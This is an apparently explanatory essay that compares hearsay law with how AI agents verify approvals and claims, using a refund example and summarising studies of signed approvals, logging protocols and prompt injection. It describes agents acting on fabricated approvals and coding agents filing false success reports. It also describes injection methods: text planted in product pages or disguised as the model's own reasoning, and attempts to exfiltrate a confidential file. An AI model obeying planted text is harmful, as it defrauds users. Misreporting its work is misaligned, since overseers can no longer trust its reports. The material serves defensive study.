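The appeals judge Posner (1999), in *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Darwin Montana, Defendant-appellant*, disagreed. Dodd had made a demand, and a speaker who makes a demand, a promise or an offer commits to something without claiming that anything is true. If Dodd had said "your father has promised me $10,000", the statement would have been hearsay, because its value would have depended on whether the father had made the promise.

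The manager's "I approve" is like Dodd's demand, and the support agent's statement that "the finance manager approved a $120 refund on order 81" is like the sentence about the father's promise.

Contracts work the same way. Mondaq's *An Evidence Refresher for Trial Lawyers Contracts Are Not Hearsay* quotes the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, which called a hearsay objection to a signed agreement "inapposite". The court explained that a contract has legal reality "independent of the truth of any statement contained in it". Two parties create legal rights by signing one, whatever they privately think.

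In Montana's case, the only remaining question of credibility was whether the marshal had reported the demand correctly. The same question would arise if a clerk testified to hearing the manager approve the refund. A signed approval gives the payments agent the manager's exact words, so the support agent's perception, memory, narration and sincerity no longer matter. In Roth's terms, the support agent becomes a conduit, and even if it is careless or dishonest, it cannot alter the approval undetected.

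This benefit depends on who signs what. If the support agent signs its own statement that the manager approved, the payments agent receives authenticated hearsay. Companies that make every agent sign every message will collect many such statements. The signatures help them trace errors and stop outsiders from posing as the support agent, but they don't show that the manager approved.

A signed approval is still only evidence, because the payments agent never saw the manager press a button and has to infer it from the signature. But that inference depends on who could use the key, which the shop can control in advance, rather than on whether a witness gave an accurate account. Courts would treat the remaining doubt as a matter of authentication.

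More seriously, the payments agent may need facts as well as permission. If the manager approved the refund on condition that the item came back damaged, someone has to establish that it did, and a signature on the warehouse's statement doesn't prove that the statement is true. The manager may also have withdrawn the approval since signing it. An expiry time limits that risk, and a record signed by the approval system could show whether the approval still stands.

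The shop also has to decide how far to follow contract law in ignoring what the signer was thinking. If any approval signed with the manager's key counts, the payments agent never has to guess whether the manager read it properly. But an attacker who can't steal the key can try to get the manager to approve a bad refund among fifty good ones.

### Authority has to come from somewhere else

Under Rule 801(d)(2), a statement can't be the only proof of its speaker's authority. The sentence that sets this limit used to be the rule's last, but the text that the U.S. House of Representatives printed with the December 2024 amendments adds one after it about parties whose claims derive from the speaker's. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) amended the rule again, effective December 1, 2026, but changed only a provision on witnesses' earlier inconsistent statements.

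The sentence grew out of *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), a conspiracy case in which the Supreme Court held that a judge may consider an alleged conspirator's own words in deciding whether a conspiracy existed. The Court left open whether those words could be enough on their own. According to the committee's 1997 note, which the U.S. Government Publishing Office prints with the rule, every appeals court that had resolved the issue required additional evidence. The committee wrote that requirement into the rule and extended it to employees and authorized speakers. The judge must also consider the surrounding circumstances, such as who the speaker was, the context, and any evidence that supports what the speaker said. The judge then decides whether the speaker more likely than not had authority.

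A digital signature is good evidence of only one of those circumstances, the speaker's identity. If a message says "I am the finance manager and may approve refunds up to $5,000", a valid signature shows only that the owner of some key signed that claim. The shop needs a separate list of each key's role and each role's limit, and neither the support agent nor the sender should be able to edit it.

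The manager can also delegate the power to approve refunds, though only someone who holds that power can do so. Suppose the manager signs a statement that the support agent may approve refunds up to $150 until Friday, and the shop's rules allow this. The support agent's "I approve", signed with its own key, would then be an operative act for order 81.

Software can apply this rule more strictly than a court does. A judge weighs the circumstances and decides whether authority is more likely than not, while the payments software can look up the key, find the limit and refuse anything above it. Whoever maintains the list then has to make the difficult judgments and must, for example, remove a manager's key on the day the manager leaves.

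### What happened when researchers tested agents

Zhu and colleagues built an experimental framework around these distinctions. In their main example, which resembles order 81, an agent receives a signed claim that someone approved a $100 expense, but the official record shows no approval. They describe a group of agents with three separate structures. The communication structure records who can send messages to whom. The authorization structure lists the groups of signers who can approve each action. The execution structure records who can ask a tool to act and whether the tool checks the proof before acting.

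In the shop, the support agent can send messages but cannot approve refunds. The payments agent can request a payment but cannot approve one, and the payment tool may refuse the request.

From the authorization structure Zhu and colleagues derive a number that they call the authority cut. If 𝒬 is the collection of signer groups that can approve an action, the authority cut κ is the size of the smallest group:

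κ = min |Q|, over all groups Q in 𝒬

An attacker who wants a valid proof of a false approval must control at least κ signers. κ is 1 when one manager can approve a refund alone, and 2 when the shop needs any two of three managers. Exceptions can lower κ without anyone noticing. For example, if the shop also accepts the chief executive's approval alone in emergencies, κ falls back to 1.

This result assumes that different people control the keys and that nobody shares or forges them. It also assumes that the verifier works properly but has no independent way to look up the truth, and that honest signers never sign unsupported false claims. The last assumption is probably the least realistic for an ordinary office, where a manager who believes a convincing email may sign a false approval even if no attacker has access to the key.

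#### Signatures and trust

The researchers tested fixed versions of four models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick. Not every experiment included all four models. Each task came in two versions, one with a true claim and one with a false claim. The model read the same text in both, so it could not tell whether the claim was true. The researchers used these pairs to measure how far a model relied on what it read.

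In one experiment with 24 tasks, Zhu and colleagues compared unsigned claims with claims from an authenticated sender who had delegated authority. When the claims were false, Claude chose the protected action, such as a payment, 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points more often if the sender was authenticated, and Nemotron did so 33.3 to 37.5 points more often. The increases were similar for true claims, so authentication made both models more willing to act but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

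That isn't necessarily a mistake by the models. The design put the same credentials on true and false claims, so the credentials had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning they gave no evidence either way. In a well-run organization, valid signatures should be far more common on real approvals than on false ones, so an agent would be right to trust signed approvals more. But it may give the same trust to credentials that an attacker has obtained or merely described.

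In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of source labels by giving three models the same kinds of claims with different labels, on 60 new tasks. The table gives the percentage of false claims on which each model chose the protected action.

| Model | Unsigned | Verified identity | Out-of-date or out-of-scope source | Metadata with no authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
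| Nemotron | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |
| Llama | 98.3 | 98.3 | 46.7 | 95.0 |

Claude never acted, and Llama nearly always did unless the label showed a problem. Oddly, Nemotron stopped acting altogether when shown a verified identity, whether the claim was true or false, and acted most often when shown metadata that gave nobody any authority. Claude's failure to act here doesn't contradict its earlier increase, because the tasks were different and the first experiment had added delegated authority as well as identity. But the variation between models is a strong reason not to let a model decide whether text that looks like a signature is good enough.

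#### Requests and payments

In the test with the clearest results, each model received 240 false claims with proofs that failed the rules. Llama requested the protected action in 54.2% of these trials, Nemotron in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8%, and Claude in none. None of the 257 requests led to an action, because a gate, a fixed program check between the request and the tool, refused them all.

The zero follows from the design, since a gate that works correctly can't accept an invalid proof. The request rates are the finding about the models. If the shop had connected the payment tool directly to Llama or Nemotron, more than half of these false claims would have led to payments. After each refusal, the researchers showed the model the current official record, and the model then chose a safe next step every time. That is reassuring, though the models had already seen the correct answer.

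A language model that only reads a description of a signature can't do the arithmetic that checks it, though it can notice a visible problem, such as an old date. Zhu and colleagues tested ten kinds of defect, and only the replay of an out-of-date proof clearly reduced requests in at least three models. An agent could call a program to check the signature, but the program would then be doing the checking, so the shop might as well make the check compulsory.

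The gate does not protect against a compromised signer. In a test with Llama, the gate blocked every false claim when the attacker controlled fewer signers than the authority cut, and accepted every one when the attacker controlled enough. Only Llama was tested because Claude and Nemotron had failed a preliminary screening. The researchers acknowledge that the screening depended partly on expected behaviour and could exclude cautious models. The 100% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often agents in general would make such requests, but it confirms that a gate checking only signatures will accept a false claim with a valid proof.

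Requiring more signers can also keep agents from acting on true claims. In another experiment, Claude requested the protected action on 40% of false claims when the rule required one signer, whom the attacker controlled. When the rule required two of three signers and the attacker controlled two, Claude did so on only 3.3% of false claims. But it also acted on just 0.8% of true claims under that rule, so it was refusing almost everything. A shop that adopted such a rule would need to check that its agents still pay refunds that two managers have properly signed.

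Zhu and colleagues also varied the route that messages took. When the final wording stayed the same, none of 27 comparisons between routes showed a large effect. When intermediate agents could rewrite the message, the route changed how often false claims led to action by up to 33 points, and the direction depended on the model. Valid proofs survived at least 97.5% of the time even on one of the routes with rewriting. This fits the purpose of a signature, which software can pass along unchanged while agents rephrase everything around it.

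All the tasks were synthetic, and a final experiment meant to join the three structures failed its quality checks, so the study can't show how often real companies pay on false approvals. It does show that measurements of a model's requests and a tool's actions can differ by more than 50 points. A company that measures only one may therefore badly misjudge its agents.

### The refund odds with a signature

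Suppose the manager now signs 95% of the approvals they give, and a valid signature also appears on 2% of the requests they did not approve. (Both figures are again invented.) The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 2, or 47.5, compared with 19 for the support agent's unsigned report. If the manager approves half of 1,000 requests, the 500 approved requests produce 475 valid signatures and the other 500 produce 10, so about 98% of the requests with valid signatures (475 of 485) were approved. Paying $120 on each signed request would lose about $2.50 on average, compared with $6 for paying on unsigned reports.

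Nearly all of the 2% would come from a stolen laptop, malicious software, or a colleague using the manager's unlocked screen, and almost none from someone breaking the cryptography. The shop would therefore gain more from protecting the key than from making it longer. For a careful shop 2% is pessimistic, because it means one in fifty unapproved requests involves a misused key. Halving it would double the ratio to 95.

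Requiring signatures from two of three managers could help much more. If each manager's key had an independent 2% chance of signing an unapproved request, the chance that at least two would sign it would be about 0.12%. If real approvals still collected two signatures 95% of the time, two signatures would be around 800 times as likely on an approved request as on an unapproved one. But if all three keys sit on one server, a single break-in gives the attacker all of them. The authority cut is still nominally 2, but the chance of a false proof returns to roughly 2%.

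Once the manager normally signs approvals, a missing signature becomes evidence against approval. With the original figures, 5% of approved requests and 98% of unapproved ones arrive unsigned, which gives a ratio of about 0.05. Suppose the support agent then sends its usual unsigned report, which has a ratio of 19 and is independent of the missing signature. Multiplying the ratios gives about 0.97, so a 50% chance of approval becomes about 49%. Before the shop introduced signatures, the same report would have raised it to 95%. The payments agent should now ask why the message didn't include the signed approval.

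## Can a message carry proof of the event it reports?

A signed approval works because the manager's words are themselves the approval. Much of what agents tell one another instead describes events, such as "the tests passed" or "I fetched the order". Signing such a message doesn't make it true. But software often takes part in the event and can record it as it happens, so the receiver can check the record instead of believing the sender.

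The sender's own account is often poor evidence. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' activity records and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Of 339 such claims that agents admitted after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent reported that its repair would ensure that a database had the tables it needed. The report was easy to believe because the agent had changed the code, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors because the new routine discarded every instruction in the file.

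Other studies found similar problems. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those runs ended in a misleading report. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the actual state of a database. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures came with a report of success. Even if those agents also reported every real success, the likelihood ratio of "done" would be only 100 divided by 75.8, or about 1.3, which is close to no evidence. These were benchmark tasks, and the support agent may do better.

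### A recorder outside the agent's control

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a protocol called Proof-Carrying Messages. Its main example is also a $120 refund on order 81. One agent asks another for the refund and makes three claims: a person approved refunds of up to $200 on this order, the refund software passed its tests, and the agent fetched the order from a named server. For each claim, the protocol requires an attested record, meaning one that a party other than the agent wrote and signed.

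A signing service produces these records. It holds all the keys and runs where the agent can't interfere with it, for instance on another machine. The agent submits each tool call to the service, which records the call and then allows it, refuses it or asks a person. For calls that matter, a separate program, the executor, runs the tool and reports the result directly to the service. All the records go into an append-only log, which means the service can add entries but should never change or remove them.

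The payments agent needs to check that a record is in this log, and it can do so without downloading the whole log. The service computes a hash of each record (the same kind of digest that a signature uses), combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, is left. It then signs the root.

Suppose the log has eight records and the manager's approval is record 4. The support agent sends the approval with three hashes: that of record 3, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. Writing H for the hash function, the payments agent's software computes h₄ from the approval and then:

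1. h₃₋₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
2. h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₋₂, h₃₋₄)
3. root = H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈)

If the result equals the signed root, the approval is in the log. If anyone has changed even one character of the approval, the roots won't match. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof. For a log of *n* records, the proof needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, so 20 are enough for a million records.

An inclusion proof can't show that the service has kept its promise never to rewrite the log. To check this, the protocol allows outside witnesses, who countersign a new root only if it is consistent with the roots they have already seen.

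### The refund message, step by step

With this protocol in place, the refund on order 81 would go as follows:

1. The support agent asks the signing service for permission to request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 during the next hour.
2. The service records the request and puts it to the finance manager.
3. The manager approves. The service records the answer and issues a signed grant with exactly those terms.
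4. The support agent writes its message, which requests $120 and claims that the manager approved. It attaches the grant, the records of the approval and their inclusion proofs.
5. The service adds the time and a one-time number, and signs the message as coming from the support agent. It would refuse to sign in another agent's name.
6. The payments agent's software checks the signature, the recipient and the one-time number, so that nobody can reuse the message. It checks that $120 and order 81 fall within the grant.
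7. The software checks each record and decides whether the records establish the claim.

The last step requires three linked records: the call that needed approval, the service's question to the manager, and the manager's answer. An early draft required only the answer. Because agents choose the names of their own calls, an agent could name a harmless file-reading call "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it, and present the approval as permission for a refund.

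Each claim gets one of three results. It is proven if an attested record establishes exactly what it states. It is unproven if the evidence is missing, inconclusive or only the agent's word. It is failed if the claim is malformed, the evidence doesn't pass the checks, or the records don't support the claim. The results for "the refund tests passed" show the differences:

| Evidence with the message | Result |
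|---|---|
| The executor's record that the tests ran and passed | Proven |
| None | Unproven |
| The support agent's own report that they passed | Unproven |
| The executor's record that they failed | Failed |
| A record that somebody has altered | Failed |

If any claim fails verification, the software rejects the whole message. If no claim fails but some are unproven, it accepts the message with a warning, and the payments agent should treat the unproven claims as the sender's word. Missing evidence therefore doesn't make an honest agent look like a liar. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the software accepted all 60 with the warning.

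### Why the agent's own report never counts

The support agent can also run a tool itself and tell the signing service what happened. The service logs this as the agent's report, and such reports can't make a claim proven, however many there are. Labelling the report as the executor's doesn't change this, because the software reads the source from a field that only the service fills in.

A logged report, like a signed one, is still only the agent's word that the event happened, even though the log is secure and the agent may be honest.

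Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a more general argument in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Suppose an agent writes its own log and leaves out a payment that nobody approved. The log is identical to the one it would have written if it had never made the payment, so no check that reads only this log can tell the two cases apart, however well signatures protect the entries. They cite an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A tamper-evident seal on that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

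The same problem arises if the manager clicks "OK" in the support agent's chat window. Unless an independent service also records the click, the payments agent has only the support agent's account of it. Zhao and colleagues therefore want anyone who makes a claim about an agent to say who writes the records that would settle it.

### The benchmark

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from actual runs, in which software ran tests, fetched pages, wrote files and processed approvals. Of these, 712 were false, in 16 classes that included invented events, altered records, expired grants and replayed messages. The labels came from what had happened in each run, not from the protocol's verdicts.

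The protocol accepted 10 of the 712 false messages (1.4%), rejected 626 and gave 76 the "unproven" warning. All 10 accepted messages relied on stale evidence, meaning a true record of something that had since changed. In five, the sender cited tests that had passed, but the tests had failed after somebody changed the code. In the other five, the sender cited an earlier version of a file that had since been overwritten.

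For comparison, Ghosh built models of what six deployed protocols let a receiver check. They accepted between 504 and 712 of the same messages.

| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A, a standard for messages between agents) | 712 |
| A2A with a signed description of the sender | 712 |
| uAgents: sender's signature and recipient | 702 |
| RFC 9421: signed web requests, with replay checks | 682 |
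| SCITT: records in a public-style log | 550 |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent: signed purchase permissions | 509 |
| AP2: signed purchase permissions | 504 |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | 365 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 |

Ghosh designed the protocol, built the benchmark, chose the classes of lie and wrote the models of the competitors. Ghosh added those models after the main results and based them on the published specifications, without running the competing software. AP2 and Verifiable Intent are meant to show that someone authorized a purchase, so letting through the 450 false messages about tests, websites or files is hardly a fault in them. The narrower, useful finding is that even three protocols together accepted about half the lies, because none of them has a rule that ties a claim to a record written by someone other than the sender.

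The 1.4% also doesn't estimate how often the protocol would fail in use, because Ghosh decided how many lies of each kind to include. The protocol accepted all ten messages whose only flaw was stale evidence, and an attacker who knew this would send nothing else. The score also partly reflects repairs made after the first full run, when the protocol accepted 23 of 687 lies. Some of those lies used the manager's approval of a $5 refund to support a $50 request. Ghosh fixed the faults, added messages to test the fixes and ran the benchmark again.

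To Ghosh's credit, he wrote down the targets beforehand and reports the two that the protocol missed, which were to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of honest claims with proper records. It proved 76 of 78 such claims, or 97.4%. The two it failed to prove were claims to have reached a website that had returned "page not found", which the executor had recorded as an error. The protocol met the other two targets. It left all 72 claims that rested on an agent's own report unproven, and two separately written checking programs agreed on every message.

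The overhead is small. A message with one claim is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes and takes about a millisecond to check. The sender may, however, wait about a second for a signed root that covers its latest records.

### How courts treat routine records

One might think that checkable records are where messages between agents leave hearsay behind, since Maria's neighbour has nothing similar to offer. But courts also prefer some records to people's accounts, and for much the same reasons. Rule 803(6), as U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* prints it, admits business records even though they are hearsay. Its conditions match the protocol closely:

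| Rule 803(6) | Proof-Carrying Messages |
|---|---|
| Someone made the record at or near the time of the event | The signing service adds and dates each record as it arrives |
| The information came from someone with knowledge | The executor that ran the tool, or the person who approved, supplies it |
| A business kept such records as a regular practice | Every tool call goes through the service |
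| A custodian or a written certification shows all this | The signed root and inclusion proof show that the record is in the log |
| The opponent does not show that the record is untrustworthy | The receiver chooses in advance which signing services to trust |

The Advisory Committee's notes, which the U.S. Code (2013) prints with the rule, give several reasons why such records are unusually reliable. Businesses check them systematically and depend on them, regular recording produces "habits of precision", and employees have a duty to be accurate. Software has no duties, but it follows the same procedure every time, so a faulty recorder may repeat its mistake in every entry, while a tired clerk makes only occasional ones.

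The exception has a counterpart to the rule against self-reports. In *Johnson v. Lutz*, a New York case from 1930, a police officer's report included what a bystander had said about an accident. The court excluded the report because the bystander, unlike the officer, had no duty to give an accurate account. The Committee explains in its notes that when the informant is outside the routine, "scrupulous accuracy" in writing down the information doesn't help. A log that faithfully records the support agent's claim has the same defect.

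In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway offered as evidence its engineer's report on a collision at a crossing. The Supreme Court upheld the report's exclusion because the railway had prepared it for a lawsuit, not for running trains. By the same reasoning, a log entry the signing service makes for every refund deserves more trust than a summary the support agent writes to get one refund approved.

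So the analogy holds better here than its critics allow. Evidence law favors routine, independent records over other second-hand information, for reasons an engineer would recognize.

In some ways the law is more lenient than Proof-Carrying Messages. The Committee noted that courts had not traditionally excluded records just because they were self-serving, and one judge remarked that otherwise hardly any grocer's account book would be admissible. Proof-Carrying Messages never accepts an agent's word as proof, but it does accept records from a service that the agent's employer may run. If the payments agent belongs to a bank, the shop's signing service is similar to the grocer's account book, and the bank has to decide whether to trust the shop.

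Rule 803(7) also lets a party use the absence of an entry in a business's records to show that something didn't happen, if the business regularly recorded such things. The payments agent can't infer that an event didn't happen because the message includes no record of it, since the support agent chooses which records to attach. The payments agent would need access to the complete approval log, or an answer from someone who has it.

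### The recorder can be wrong

The payments agent has to trust the signing service instead of the support agent. Anyone who steals the service's key can forge messages, grants and log entries, since the current version uses one key for all three. Witnesses can expose a forged log, but they don't countersign messages or grants. The service also relies on the executors. If one recorded a successful web request under the name of a test-running tool, the software could accept that record as proof that tests had passed.

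Still, a small service that only records and signs is easier to protect than a language model that reads customers' emails. The shop can also choose a different recorder. In Figuera's *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that the agent calls signs the receipt, so a payment company could attest to the payments it makes. This removes the need to trust a recorder on the agent's side, but every company the agent calls has to cooperate. Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) has the software that runs the agent sign a receipt for each tool call, then compares the model's claims with the receipts. Only someone with the secret key can check those receipts, so the method is better suited to use within one company than to messages between two companies.

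### A true record can be out of date

Suppose the manager approves the refund at 10:00, learns at 10:20 that the customer has already received a replacement, and withdraws the approval. At 10:40 the support agent sends its message with the records from 10:00. The records are genuine, and the payments agent's software accepts them. The current protocol has no way to revoke a grant before it expires, which can be up to 24 hours after the approval.

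The business-records exception has the same gap. It requires a record to be made "at or near the time" of the event, but doesn't limit how old the record can be when it is used. A ledger entry from March can be excellent evidence of the balance in March but weak evidence of the balance today.

Ghosh suggests that receivers set an age limit, counted from the oldest record in the evidence, since a sender can always add a newer one. A limit of 15 minutes would stop the 10:40 message, but not one sent at 10:12 after a withdrawal at 10:05. For files, the receiver can use a better test and compare the file it holds with the hash in the record.

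A planned version would have the signing service mark the latest record in the sender's session, and require the sender to attach every record since the event. The sender couldn't hide a later test failure, but each record would add about a kilobyte to the message. The records wouldn't cover other sessions, so they would miss the manager's withdrawal if the manager made it in one of those. For a refund, it is probably simpler for the payments agent to ask the approval system, just before paying, whether the approval still stands.

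### Claims that leave no record

The protocol can prove only four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a person approved a call, that the agent reached a website, and that it wrote a particular file. Even these claims are narrower than they sound. For example, "the tests passed" means only that a certain command ran and reported success, which it might do even if somebody had configured it to run no tests.

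Judgments are harder to prove than events. Neither a signature nor a log entry can show that a warehouse worker was right to call an item damaged. Rule 803(6) goes further than the protocol because it covers opinions and diagnoses as well as events. A court could admit the worker's entry as evidence of the damage, and the other side could still dispute it. The payments agent has to decide how far to trust the warehouse.

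Software can record even less about intentions. The support agent may correctly report that the manager "wants to keep this customer happy", but no tool call records what the manager wants. Rule 803(3) lets courts admit a person's statement of their own present intent. The shop's equivalent would be a message from the manager. Zhao and colleagues point out that even a complete set of records can't show what an approver understood or intended.

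If the manager approved the refund by phone, the approval left no record. The manager could enter it in the system afterwards, and the payments agent could then rely on the entry as a new approval, whatever the manager said on the phone. If the manager can't be reached, the support agent's message is still an unsupported claim, and the protocol will correctly mark it unproven.

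## What if an attacker invented the speaker?

The likelihood ratio of 19 for the support agent's report was based on accidental false reports, which happened in 5% of the cases without approval. An attacker who wants $120 can cause false reports on purpose. Suppose the attacker finds a text that makes the support agent report approval in 90% of the cases where the manager gave none. The ratio falls to 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06. If 500 of 1,000 requests have approval, the agent produces 475 true reports and 450 false ones, so a report raises the chance of approval from 50% to only about 51%. Paying $120 on each report would lose about $58 per report on average, compared with $6 before.

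Attackers probably don't send every unapproved request. If they send one in ten, and the support agent makes its usual 5% of mistakes on the rest, the rate of false reports is 13.5%, the ratio is about 7, and a report raises an even chance that the request was approved to about 88%. But attackers decide how many requests to send. If they add 1,000 to the shop's usual 1,000, the payments agent receives 475 true reports and 925 false ones, so only about a third of the reports are right. The support agent's record from last month, however good, doesn't limit how far attackers can lower that share.

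### Why hearsay law leaves invention to the cross-examiner

Maria's neighbour could have made up the whole conversation, but the hearsay rule does little to address that risk. Friedman (2009), in *Comments on the Proposed Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3)*, explained that the rule exists mainly because the out-of-court statement may be untrue, not because the witness reporting it may be lying. The witness is in court, under oath and open to questions, so jurors can deal with such a lie as they would with any other. According to a committee note reproduced by the Colorado Judicial Branch, the credibility of an in-court witness "does not present a hearsay question".

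Some courts have still worried that a witness might invent the speaker's statement. One exception to the hearsay rule admits statements that could get the speaker into serious trouble, such as a third person's confession to the crime. A defendant's friend has an obvious reason to invent such a confession, and several federal courts considered the friend's credibility before admitting it. Friedman objected that courts don't usually exclude a type of testimony just because it is often false. Under the committee's 2010 note, printed with the rule by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, judges should also leave the friend's credibility to the jury. The exception still requires corroborating circumstances in criminal cases, and Friedman traces that requirement partly to the original drafters' suspicion that witnesses would fabricate confessions.

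The law recognizes that a speaker may be invented. It can rely mostly on cross-examination to expose this because the likely inventor is the witness. For order 81, the inventor may be a stranger who sent an email last week, and the support agent may have passed on its contents accurately.

An attacker has at least three ways to get a false approval to the payments agent:

- **An invented speaker.** The support agent reads that "the deputy finance manager" approved the refund, but the shop has no deputy finance manager.
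- **Forged words.** The finance manager exists but didn't write the email that carries the manager's name.
- **A steered agent.** Planted text leads the support agent to request the refund itself, and the agent signs the request with its own valid key.

### The impostor witness

An invented speaker resembles an impostor who testifies or telephones under a false name. According to the notes on Rule 901 in the United States Code, courts agree that a caller's "mere assertion of his identity" is not enough without further evidence, such as a familiar voice or knowledge that only the real person would have. A call to a listed number is better evidence, because the telephone company, not the speaker, links the number to the person. The payments agent can likewise look up the supposed manager in the staff directory and use the contact details there, never the ones in the message.

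Courts also hesitate to accept an unidentified bystander's statement as the only proof that the bystander saw the event, according to the notes on Rule 803. A message that "a manager" approved the refund deserves similar caution.

An invented approval can do damage even when no agent accepts it. An attacker who can't use one to steal a refund might still be able to stop honest customers from getting theirs. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a chain of four agents, in which one retrieved documents and another reviewed each task before a third carried it out. They planted a fabricated approval in a retrieved document. Over three runs of 60 tasks, the reviewing agent approved none of the unsafe tasks, but it also blocked about half of the legitimate ones because it treated the fabricated approval as suspicious.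 Adding an agent that deleted such claims before the review cut the share of legitimate tasks blocked to 7%, though the reviewing agent then approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, which a later check stopped. All the agents ran on one model, so the percentages may differ for other models.

### The forged document

Courts handle a forged letter from the manager under the rules on authentication. Rule 901 lets a party use a letter's contents and internal patterns to authenticate it, and the rule's notes accept that language patterns may indicate authenticity "or its opposite". Such evidence was more useful when imitating a person's style took skill. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026), the Committee had by May prepared, but not approved, a new Rule 901(c) for deepfakes (convincing fakes made with AI). A party challenging an item would first need enough evidence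 to support a finding that it was a deepfake. The party offering it would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic.

This procedure depends on an opponent with the time and motive to object, and no such opponent is present when the payments agent decides. A simpler remedy is for the shop to require the manager's digital signature on every approval, whether or not anyone suspects a forgery. Signatures fail if the attacker controls the manager's key, but they make forged words the easiest of the three attacks to stop.

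### The coached witness

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material that an agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. Signatures don't stop an attacker from steering the support agent this way, because the agent signs with its own key after reading the planted text. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sums up the problem as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy.

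Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) demonstrated this in *Whispers of Wealth* on a shopping agent that used AP2, Google's protocol for signed purchase permissions. They asked the agent for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials without an attack, it ranked suitable products first. In ten trials with text planted in a product description, it ranked the attacker's product first every time, and six of those rankings clearly contradicted what the user wanted. The permissions for such a purchase would carry valid signatures, because the attack takes effect before anyone signs. The test used one request and one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the user still had to approve the basket before paying.

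The steered agent is rather like a coached witness, the right person repeating somebody else's words. A cross-examiner can ask whom the witness met before the trial. Rule 801(d)(1)(B) also lets a party answer a charge of "recent improper influence" with the witness's earlier consistent statement. Rerunning the support agent without the planted text allows a similar but more powerful comparison, provided that somebody suspects the text. The analogy is also weaker because a coached witness usually knows about the coaching and may admit it, while a steered agent may have no usable record that the instruction came from a stranger.

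### How a model tells speakers apart

However well Maria's neighbour lies, the judge knows that the neighbour is speaking. Jurors may forget who said what, but a witness can't make them mistake testimony for the judge's instructions. The comparison with lying witnesses breaks down because planted text can do roughly this to a language model.

A model receives its instructions, the customer's messages, the results from its tools and its own reasoning as a single stream of text. Labels in the stream mark the role of each part, meaning its source and how much authority it has. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models often go by how a text sounds instead. They call this role confusion, and they measured it with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state:

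1. They took passages of ordinary web text and put each one under five labels in turn: system instructions, user message, the model's reasoning, the model's answer, and tool output.
2. They ran the model on the passages and recorded the numbers it computed internally for each word or part of a word.
3. They trained a classifier to predict the label from those numbers. Since the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect.
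4. They applied the classifier to real conversations, where it gave the probability that the model was representing a piece of text as the user's, as its own reasoning, and so on.

Changing the labels had little effect on the results, which suggests that the models did not rely much on them. In a conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct labels, 83% when the researchers removed all the labels, and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as coming from the user. When they relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output, the messages still scored 76% to 88% as the user's in all four models they tested.

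Courts don't accept a caller's word about who is calling, but these models' internal states also partly reflected claims about a passage's source. In a set of planted passages, 24% included a claim to be from the user, and these made up all of the top 5% for resemblance to a user's message.

Ye and colleagues tested whether role confusion affects what agents do by making 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a confidential file. The agent's task was to summarize a web page that contained the planted command. The command stayed the same, but the text around it varied. When they grouped the attempts by how strongly the probe classified the command as the user's, the success rate rose from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest.

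Those figures show a correlation, since the surrounding texts may have differed in other ways that mattered. A second experiment gives better evidence of cause. The researchers planted text that resembled a model's own reasoning and argued for a harmful request. Rewording the text in a different style while keeping the argument cut its success rate from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments succeeded almost as often as plausible ones, 60% of the time compared with 63%. If the payments agent is similar, a planted text about order 81 may not need a good reason for the refund, as long as it sounds like the agent's own reasoning.

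### Is the true source missing, or just ignored?

Later studies support a more modest claim than Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adapted the role probe to two newer open models and compared it with four other ways of detecting attacks. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For the two models, the role probe scored 0.82 and 0.80 on successful attacks and 0.63 and 0.76 on failed ones. A method that tracks how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's task scored 0.95 and 0.89 on successful attacks. Role confusion therefore seems to be part of what happens in an attack, but it is probably not the most informative thing to measure.

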